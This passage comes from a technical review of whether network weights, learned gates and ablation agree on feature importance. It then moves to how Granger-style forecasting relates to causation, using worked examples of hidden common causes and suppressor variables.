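Across all twelve inputs, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.94, so both methods give nearly the same ranking. The relative sizes differ, however. Cleanliness is about a quarter as important as frequency by one method and a fourteenth as important by the other.

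This is good evidence that Olden's score can match an input intervention, but these data made agreement more likely. All the inputs used the same scale from 0 to 10, and better service in any respect probably raises the overall rating, so an input's positive and negative contributions are unlikely to cancel. The agreement is also between averages. De Oña and Garrido don't report how well the two methods agreed within each network, which someone with only one network would need to know.

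### Learned gates in an EEG model

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an input before it reaches the rest of the network. Training sets the gates along with the other weights, and researchers often take a larger gate to mean a more important input. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues tested this in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (October 2026) by comparing gates with retrained ablation.

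Deshmukh and colleagues used the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for interacting groups of neurons that produces signals like those in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The network had to infer four parameters of the model from a signal, including the strength of the connections between neurons. They simulated noisy recordings at five electrodes and summarised each recording by seven features, such as its total power and dominant frequency. Each training run used 32,768 simulations.

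A small extra network received all seven features, averaged over the electrodes, and computed a gate for each feature in each case. One version used independent sigmoid gates, and the other used softmax gates, which add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Deshmukh and colleagues scored each feature by standardising it, multiplying its absolute value by its gate and averaging the result over cases.

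For the ablation they removed one feature at a time, retrained the network from scratch on the same simulations and measured the fall in R², a measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect estimates. They repeated everything with nine random seeds and new training simulations for each. The table gives the averages:

| Feature | Fall in R² when removed | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
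| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

Removing total power reduced accuracy five times as much as removing any other feature, yet total power ranked last by sigmoid gate score and second last by softmax gate score. The average Spearman correlation between gate scores and ablation was −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates. The gates did little harm to accuracy: R² was 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates, compared with 0.791 without gates. The sigmoid and softmax scores were fairly well correlated with each other, at 0.64, so a ranking can be reproducible and still poorly predict the effect of removing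 a feature.

The correlation was negative for all nine seeds. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, all nine would have the same sign 2 times in 512. Bad luck in training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the seeds all used the same seven features and the same simulator. A random ordering of seven features would have a correlation of −0.61 or lower with the ablation ranking just under 10% of the time. Kurtosis, skewness and Hjorth complexity are practically tied in the ablation, so their order means very little.

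Deshmukh and colleagues checked whether one or two features produced the result. Without total power, the correlation was −0.41 for both kinds of gate. Without total power or dominant frequency, it was −0.30 for sigmoid and −0.33 for softmax. Using the gates alone, without multiplying them by the features' absolute values, it was −0.30 for sigmoid and −0.21 for softmax. The correlation was negative in every check, but about half of its strength came from that multiplication.

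That multiplication can lower a feature's score for reasons unrelated to the gate. A standardised feature that follows a bell curve has an average absolute value of about 0.8. The earlier alarm, which is on one day in a hundred, has an average of only about 0.2, so with identical gates it would score about a quarter as much as the bell-curve feature. Features that are usually near their average but occasionally very large, as signal power often is, are also scored lower for this reason.

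### Gates that vary and features that overlap

A network can rely heavily on a feature whose average gate is small. The later layers can multiply the gated value by a large weight, just as they can compensate for a small first-layer weight. The gate can also be large only in the cases where the feature matters. For example, a gate that is 0.9 in a tenth of cases and 0.1 in the rest averages 0.18.

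These gates give each feature another route to the later layers, because the small extra network computes every gate from all seven features. Total power, for example, can affect the later layers by changing the gates on skewness or mobility, without passing through its own gate. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks trained together with their selectors can encode predictions in the selection.

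As with the earlier duplicated input, retraining can understate how much a network relies on overlapping features. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility had the two highest scores under both kinds of gate, but their ablation effects were small. Mobility measures a signal's average frequency, so the two features overlap, and the gated networks may have relied on both. Removing both features and retraining would have tested this.

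Total power has no such substitute. Doubling a recording's amplitude leaves the other six features unchanged, at least under their usual definitions, so only total power measures the signal's strength. A network retrained without it reached an R² of about 0.58. A gated network with an R² of 0.79 must therefore have used total power, so its low gate score was misleading.

The study gives strong evidence against the gate score for total power, but much weaker evidence that gates rank all seven features backwards. Deshmukh and colleagues ran only one set of ablations per seed, not one for each kind of gate, so they compared at least one of the gated networks with ablations of a different network design. They could have measured reliance directly by shuffling each feature in the trained gated networks, but they didn't report doing so.

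They describe the wider evidence on learned gates as mixed. TabNet, a network for tabular data, identified the relevant features in synthetic data. On a standard dataset of adult incomes, however, learned masks and attention scores agreed little with a method based on Shapley values.

### Hidden units

Other studies compare a hidden unit's weights with the damage from switching it off. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They switched off many combinations of hidden units and used Shapley values to calculate each unit's average contribution to accuracy. They compared this contribution with the average absolute weight of the connections entering and leaving the unit.

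The correlation between weights and contributions depended on the size of the network and on whether training included a penalty on the weights. Without a penalty, the correlation was almost zero in networks with about 50 hidden units, which were just enough for the task, and it rose with more units. It was higher with a penalty, and under an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, it was high for networks of every size.

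Dixit and colleagues suggest that every unit contributes in a network that is only just large enough, so large weights don't distinguish the important ones. A larger network has more units than it needs, and a penalty shrinks the weights of the extra ones. Their tests on networks with 200 hidden units fit this explanation. Switching off the 40 most important units reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without one. Switching off the other 160 had no effect on the penalised networks.

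A high correlation under an L1 penalty may therefore show only that small weights identify the idle units. Suppose 160 of 200 units have weights and contributions of zero. Among the other 40, weights and contributions each average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but are unrelated to each other. The correlation over all 200 units is then about 0.9, even though the weights can't be used to rank the 40 active units by contribution. Dixit and colleagues don't report the correlation among active units alone. Column norms would have the same problem if a penalty had shrunk many input columns to nearly zero.

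*Shannon observables* (2025) offers a better predictor of the damage from switching off a single unit. The predictor is the amount of information about the correct digit that the unit carries and the other units in its layer don't. In networks with several layers of five units each, it had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the loss of accuracy. Switching off one random unit in a layer at each training step reduced this unshared information roughly a hundredfold in that layer and left the network's accuracy essentially unchanged. Damage from ablation thus depends partly on whether other units carry the same information, which the size of a unit's own weights doesn't show.

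### Single connections

Chen, Yin and colleagues (July 2026) studied individual weights in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They use "neuron" to mean a single connection. They trained three kinds of image classifier on two sets of photographs and ranked all the weights in each network by absolute value.

In one test, Chen and colleagues measured each weight's importance by setting the weights to zero one at a time and recording the change in accuracy. At best, about 25% of the most important tenth of weights were also among the largest tenth. Random rankings would overlap by 10%, so a weight's size was informative but a poor guide to its importance. They acknowledge that these importance estimates are noisy, because removing one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy.

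Changing whole groups of weights gave a clearer result. When Chen and colleagues added the same small amount to every weight in a group, one network's accuracy loss was 45 for the largest tenth of weights, 15 for the next tenth, about 1 for the smallest tenth and 6 for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights instead raised the loss for the largest tenth to 74, but this comparison is less fair because multiplication changes large weights more. They label these losses as percentage points, which is hard to believe because dividing the weights produced a loss of 79. That would reduce a network with about 80% accuracy to about 1%, far below the 10% it could get by guessing among ten classes. The losses may be relative to the original accuracy.

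They also removed groups of weights by size and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Within that tenth, the two deeper kinds of network recovered almost fully from the loss of any narrower band except one near the top 0.1%. Most large weights were therefore replaceable. Removing the whole tenth also takes away much of a network's capacity, so the failure to recover doesn't show that each of those weights was essential.

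Chen and colleagues ranked the weights from all layers together. Layers often differ in typical weight size, so the critical band could come mostly from a few layers, and its effect might depend more on where the weights are than on how large they are. They didn't test the first layer separately.

Researchers ask a similar question about links between features, the patterns a language model represents internally. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) calculated a fixed weight for each link between an earlier and a later feature, using transcoders, which are simplified replacements for some of a model's layers. Many strong links matched those that appeared when they ran the model on relevant text, but others were hard to distinguish from noise. They therefore kept only unusually strong links, used them to predict which words would activate a feature, and checked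 the predictions by running the model. This gave a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. These percentages count features, not correct links, and many of the remaining features respond to a word only in certain contexts.

### Where agreement is most likely

Weights and ablation agreed best when a penalty had shrunk the weights of units the network didn't need, and when de Oña and Garrido averaged scores over many networks whose inputs shared a scale. However, a penalty helps separate used units from unused ones but doesn't necessarily rank the used ones, and an average over 50 networks may not describe any one of them. If the network is retrained after each ablation, agreement also requires that the inputs share little information.

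Very little of this evidence concerns first-layer weights alone. The bus survey and the favourable ecological simulation used Olden's score, which includes the output weights. The closest substitute is the simplified form of Garson's algorithm, but the two simulation studies gave opposite results on whether it is better than Olden's score. The gates in the EEG study vary from case to case, unlike first-layer weights. The remaining studies concern the inside of the network.

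The strongest results for column norms come from comparisons with derivatives, not with ablation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found close agreement in trained networks, but DAGMA's column norms and DAGMA-DCE's derivatives, which came from separately trained models, agreed only moderately. A high similarity can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because it may have been high before training. In one experiment by Tansley and colleagues, on a network with five linear layers, the similarity between the table of weights and the matching root of the table of derivatives was already 0.915 before training.

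None of these studies reports ranking the standardised inputs of one trained network by column norm and comparing that ranking with the results of shuffling each input and of retraining without it. That test would settle the question for someone like the hydrologist.

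## From the network's inputs to causes in the world

If all these tests agree, the hydrologist knows exactly how her network's forecast responds to each input. She may still want to know how damming a stream or draining a field would affect the river. Whether her network can help answer this depends on how prediction relates to causation, which economists and neuroscientists have disputed since Granger's 1969 paper.

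### Granger's conditions and his critics

Granger later reduced his idea to two requirements, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018) recount in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*. The cause must come before the effect and contain information about the effect that no other variable contains.

The 1969 paper also requires the series to be stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and partly random. If Xₜ = bt and Yₜ = c(t + 1) for constants b and c, an analyst can predict X perfectly from its own past or from Y's, so Granger saw no way to decide whether Y is a cause. He also restricted the forecasts to weighted sums of past values, because the best forecast could be nonlinear in complicated ways. He then used "causality" to mean "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D", where D is the set of series under study.

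Granger admitted that his definition can give "apparently silly answers". In his example, a series A drives X one step later, and Y and Z are two noisy readings of A. If the analyst records only X and Y, Y counts as a cause of X, and if the analyst records only X and Z, Z does. Granger writes that neither counts as a cause when all three are recorded, but this seems to be a slip. If A is independent over time, and A and the noise in each reading have variance 1, the remaining variance of A is 1/3 given both readings and 1/2 given only one. Dropping either reading therefore makes the forecast of X worse, so both count as causes. His main point still holds, because neither reading drives X and both stop counting as causes once A is also recorded.

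The econometrician David Hendry is much harsher about how people use the definition. Most researchers check whether adding one series' past to a model improves the fit. Hendry (2017) writes in *Granger Causality* that this procedure "cannot possibly be viewed as revealing causality". The added series may improve the fit because it is correlated with one the analyst left out, and other omitted causes or poor measurement may hide a real link. Causes can also change. Movements of money determined interest rates under the gold standard, but interest rates can affect movements of money under floating exchange rates.

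Granger himself, with Paul Newbold, suggested that "temporally related" might be a better term than "cause", according to Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word “cause” means*, a hostile essay that accuses them of abusing the English language. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive William John Granger*, write that he was disappointed to see his idea used mainly to test how well models fit existing data, because he had meant it to compare forecasts of new data. A cMLP graph is even further from that intention, since it comes from weights fitted to the training data, and forecasts of new data at most help to choose the penalty.

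### From two forecasts to one function

Granger compared a forecast that uses a series with one that doesn't. Neural methods usually train a single forecaster and examine the function it learns. Tank and colleagues assume that each series i equals a function gᵢ of the past plus noise that averages zero. They define series j as non-causal for series i if changing the past of j never changes the output of gᵢ. This output is the conditional mean, the average next value given the recorded past, and a network trained to minimize squared error estimates it.

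Usually the two definitions agree. Let μ be the conditional mean given all the series, and μ₋ⱼ the conditional mean without series j. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, show that leaving out series j raises the lowest achievable squared error by exactly

average of (μ − μ₋ⱼ)².

The best forecast therefore gets worse only if series j changes the conditional mean.

The definitions can disagree about duplicated inputs, because a network may rely on a copy it doesn't need. Suppose Z copies X one step later, and Y depends on the previous value of Z plus noise. Neither X nor Z is a cause of Y in Granger's comparison, even though Z drives Y. Barrett and Barnett (2013) defend this kind of result in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, arguing that a score of zero is correct for a fully redundant series because it has no independent influence.

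### A series that changes only the spread

A network trained on squared error can miss a series that affects only the spread of another. *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality* (Chamberlain, 1982) extends Granger's definition to whole distributions, so that it covers such effects. Under the extended definition, y does not cause x if x is independent of y's past once x's own past is known.

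Muhammad and colleagues give a simple example:

Yₜ = √(β + aX²ₜ₋₁) · εₜ

X and ε are independent of each other and over time, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With β = 0.1 and a = 0.9, the next value of Y has a variance of 0.1 if X is 0, and will usually fall between −0.6 and 0.6. If X is 2, the variance is 3.7 and the usual range is −3.8 to 3.8. The average is zero in both cases, so the best squared-error forecast is always zero, and its mean squared error is 1 whether or not it uses X. A perfectly trained cMLP would have a column of zeros for X. Derivatives, shuffling and retraining would all indicate that X is irrelevant, although forcing X to 2 would make Y far more volatile.

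To detect such links, Muhammad and colleagues train a network to predict both a mean m and a variance s², using the loss

½ log s² + (y − m)²/(2s²).

The first term penalises a large predicted variance, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with that variance. The tests used simulated systems with 27 links between series. When every link affected only the variance, the network trained with this loss had an AUROC of 1.000, while the same network trained on squared error had 0.521. When 13 links affected the mean and 14 the variance, the squared-error network scored 0.764. A method that ranked the mean links perfectly and guessed at the others would score (13 + 14/2)/27 = 0.741, so the squared-error network apparently learned almost nothing about the variance links.

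Mask2Cause takes its graph from learned gates between the series, not from first-layer weights. The same comparison includes TS-LSNM, which fits separate networks for the mean and the spread and derives links from their weights. It scored 0.737 on the variance-only system. Weights can therefore reveal some of these links if a network has to predict the variance, but no score computed from a perfect squared-error forecaster could reveal any of them.

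Predicting the variance lowered the AUROC from 0.637 to 0.605 on one set of simulated yeast genes with only 21 time points per recording, and Muhammad and colleagues recommend squared error when data are scarce. Their loss also misses a series that changes the shape of a distribution but not its mean or variance.

### A hidden common cause

A hidden common cause, like the unrecorded hill rain in the river example, is a more serious problem, because even a perfect forecast of the whole distribution doesn't solve it. Suppose nobody records a series Z that drives both X and Y:

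Xₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + noise

The values of Z are independent over time with variance 1, the noise terms are independent with variance 0.25, and all variables are normally distributed. Like the gauge, Xₜ₋₁ is an early, noisy reading of what is about to reach Y. The best coefficient on Xₜ₋₁ is its covariance with Yₜ divided by its variance, or 1/1.25 = 0.8. No other past value of X or Y improves the prediction. Using Xₜ₋₁ lowers the variance of the prediction error from 1.25 to 0.45.

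Every test of the forecaster shows that X matters. The derivative is 0.8, shuffling X raises the squared error by 1.6, and retraining without X raises it by 0.8. These results all correctly describe the forecaster or the information in the data.

Suppose someone forces X to 3 in the world. The forecast for Y becomes 2.4, but Y still averages zero because its equation doesn't contain X. If someone set X at random every day, with its usual variance, the forecaster's mean squared error would rise to 1.25 + 0.8² × 1.25 = 2.05. Always forecasting zero would do better, with an error of 1.25.

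Muhammad and colleagues tested their method with a hidden series that drove four of the ten recorded series. In a linear system, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to about 0.80, and false links among the four scored 10–22% higher than other false links. On Lorenz-96, the hidden series made almost no difference, perhaps because the nonlinear dynamics obscured its effects. The Lorenz-96 result is mildly encouraging, but an analyst with real data doesn't know what is missing or which of the two systems the data resemble.

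### Inputs that cancel noise

In the hidden-cause example, X is at least correlated with Y, but a network can also give a large weight to an input that is unrelated to the outcome.

Suppose a pressure sensor on the riverbed measures the weight of the water plus the weight of the air above it, while a barometer on the bank measures only the air. Write y for the water, d for the air and

x₁ = y + d

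x₂ = d.

Assume that y and d are independent, each with variance 1. The perfect predictor of y is x₁ − x₂, which gives the barometer a weight of −1, the same magnitude as the sensor's weight. Yet the barometer alone contains no information about the water, and tampering with it wouldn't affect the water. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it removes unwanted variation from another input. The breakfast input in the diabetes example was also a suppressor.

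Retraining without the barometer doesn't reveal the problem, because the best predictor is then x₁/2 and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. If both readings came before the outcome, the barometer would also pass Granger's test.

Haufe and colleagues (2014) brought this problem to the attention of brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers often train a linear model to infer what a person is seeing or doing from many recording channels, then draw the weights on a map of the brain. Haufe and colleagues showed that a channel containing only noise can get a large weight because it helps to clean up another channel. They proposed converting the weights into a "pattern" that shows how strongly each channel reflects the signal:

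pattern = (covariance table of the inputs × weights) / variance of the output

For the river sensors, the covariance table has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the weights are (1, −1) and the output's variance is 1. The pattern is therefore (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which correctly gives the barometer zero. But the pattern can't be used to detect a hidden common cause. In the previous example, X would still get a non-zero entry because it is correlated with the forecast.

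More elaborate explanation methods have the same weakness. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) tested methods including Shapley values and shuffling on simulated data in which they knew which inputs were related to the outcome. Most methods couldn't distinguish those inputs from suppressors. A follow-up by Wilming and colleagues (2023), *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a classifier with two inputs, only one related to the class. When the noise in the two inputs was correlated, most methods gave the unrelated input some importance.

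Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. An engineer debugging the river forecaster needs to know that a broken barometer would ruin its output, but someone looking for signs of disease in brain recordings would be misled if a channel containing only noise were marked as important. Wilming and colleagues propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. That rule excludes suppressors, but it can also exclude causes. Suppose a lamp is on only when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is set up or down at random. Neither switch's position alone is associated with whether the lamp is on, but flipping either one turns the lamp on or off.

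### When a forecast supports a causal claim

A forecast can support a causal claim if four assumptions hold:

- The records include every common cause of the series.
- Every effect takes at least one time step.
- The analyst records the series often enough to see each step.
- The remaining disturbances are independent of one another.

The structural equation for Yₜ then contains only recorded past values and a new disturbance. For any given past, the average next value in the records is the average that this equation produces. Forcing Xₜ₋₁ to a new value leaves the equation for Y unchanged and only puts a different number into it. The best forecast with that number entered is therefore the average outcome of the intervention, and the forecast's derivative is the effect of a small push one step later. (Over several steps, the push also spreads through other series, so predicting its full effect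 means running all the equations forward.)

This works only for combinations of values that can occur in the data.

Infrequent recording can hide a link or distort it. Granger considered a series Y that affects another series X one step later, with both recorded only every second step. The records therefore omit the Y value that affected each recorded X value. If Y's values are independent over time, the link doesn't appear in the records. If Y changes slowly, its current value is close to the missing one, so Y seems to affect X instantly. Granger suspected that many apparently instantaneous links in economics would disappear with more frequent data. He also noted that infrequent recording can make a one-way influence look like feedback.

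Some effects happen within one time step, or too quickly for any practical record to separate them from their causes, as when the valley rain reached the river on the same day. Adding current values to the inputs reveals the association, but time order no longer determines which variable is the cause. The analyst then needs other assumptions, such as linear equations with noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. Waxman and colleagues warn that such assumptions may be valid in one field or problem but not in another.

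The links must also stay the same throughout the record, and those between money and interest rates do not. Muhammad and colleagues simulated a link that was active only in the second half of the data. Its score was 82–95% of the average for permanent links, so the graph would include it without showing that it was absent from the first half.

### The defenders' reply

Many neuroscientists who use Granger analysis don't consider its failure to predict interventions a flaw. Barrett and Barnett say that it measures how much one series reduces the error in predicting another, and was never meant to measure the strength of a mechanism. Barnett and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that it doesn't reveal how brain circuits work, describing it as a measure of "directed information flow" whose underlying models "do not pretend to represent physical mechanism". *Analysing connectivity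 with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) treats the two methods as complementary. Granger analysis detects statistical dependence between brain regions, while dynamic causal modelling compares explicit models of how the regions affect each other. Dynamic causal modelling requires a short list of plausible circuits, so it isn't suited to exploring a system that nobody understands yet.

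This defence does not support measuring influence by the size of weights. Barrett and Barnett point out that changing the units of either series changes the regression coefficients, as it does first-layer weights, but not Granger's measure. Someone who accepts their argument should compare forecast errors with and without a series, rather than coefficients or column norms.

The defence is fair for a researcher who claims only that one series helps to predict another, but it doesn't help an engineer who uses the graph to decide which pump to repair. The phrase "information flow" is also somewhat misleading. In the hidden-cause example, X provides ½ log₂(1.25/0.45), or about 0.74 bits, of information about the next value of Y, even though X does not affect Y.

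### Two systems with identical records

Could a better test of the network's inputs distinguish a real cause from X? Consider a second system, in which X is independent over time with variance 1.25 and

Yₜ = 0.8Xₜ₋₁ + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.45 and everything again follows a bell curve. Here X really does drive Y. The variance of Y is 0.64 × 1.25 + 0.45 = 1.25, and its covariance with the previous X is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Both numbers are the same as in the hidden-cause system, and all the other covariances between different values are zero in both. Because everything follows a bell curve, the variances and covariances determine the whole distribution, so the two systems produce statistically identical records.

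Networks trained on the two systems would learn the same function. Their weights, derivatives, masking scores and retraining results would not differ systematically, even with unlimited data. But forcing X to 3 raises the next Y by 2.4 on average in the second system and has no effect on it in the first.

An experiment could show within weeks whether X drives Y. Suppose someone forces X to 3 on twenty randomly chosen days and to −3 on twenty others. The average of Y on the following days should differ between the two groups by about 4.8 if X drives Y and by about zero if it doesn't. Chance would typically change that difference by less than 0.4.
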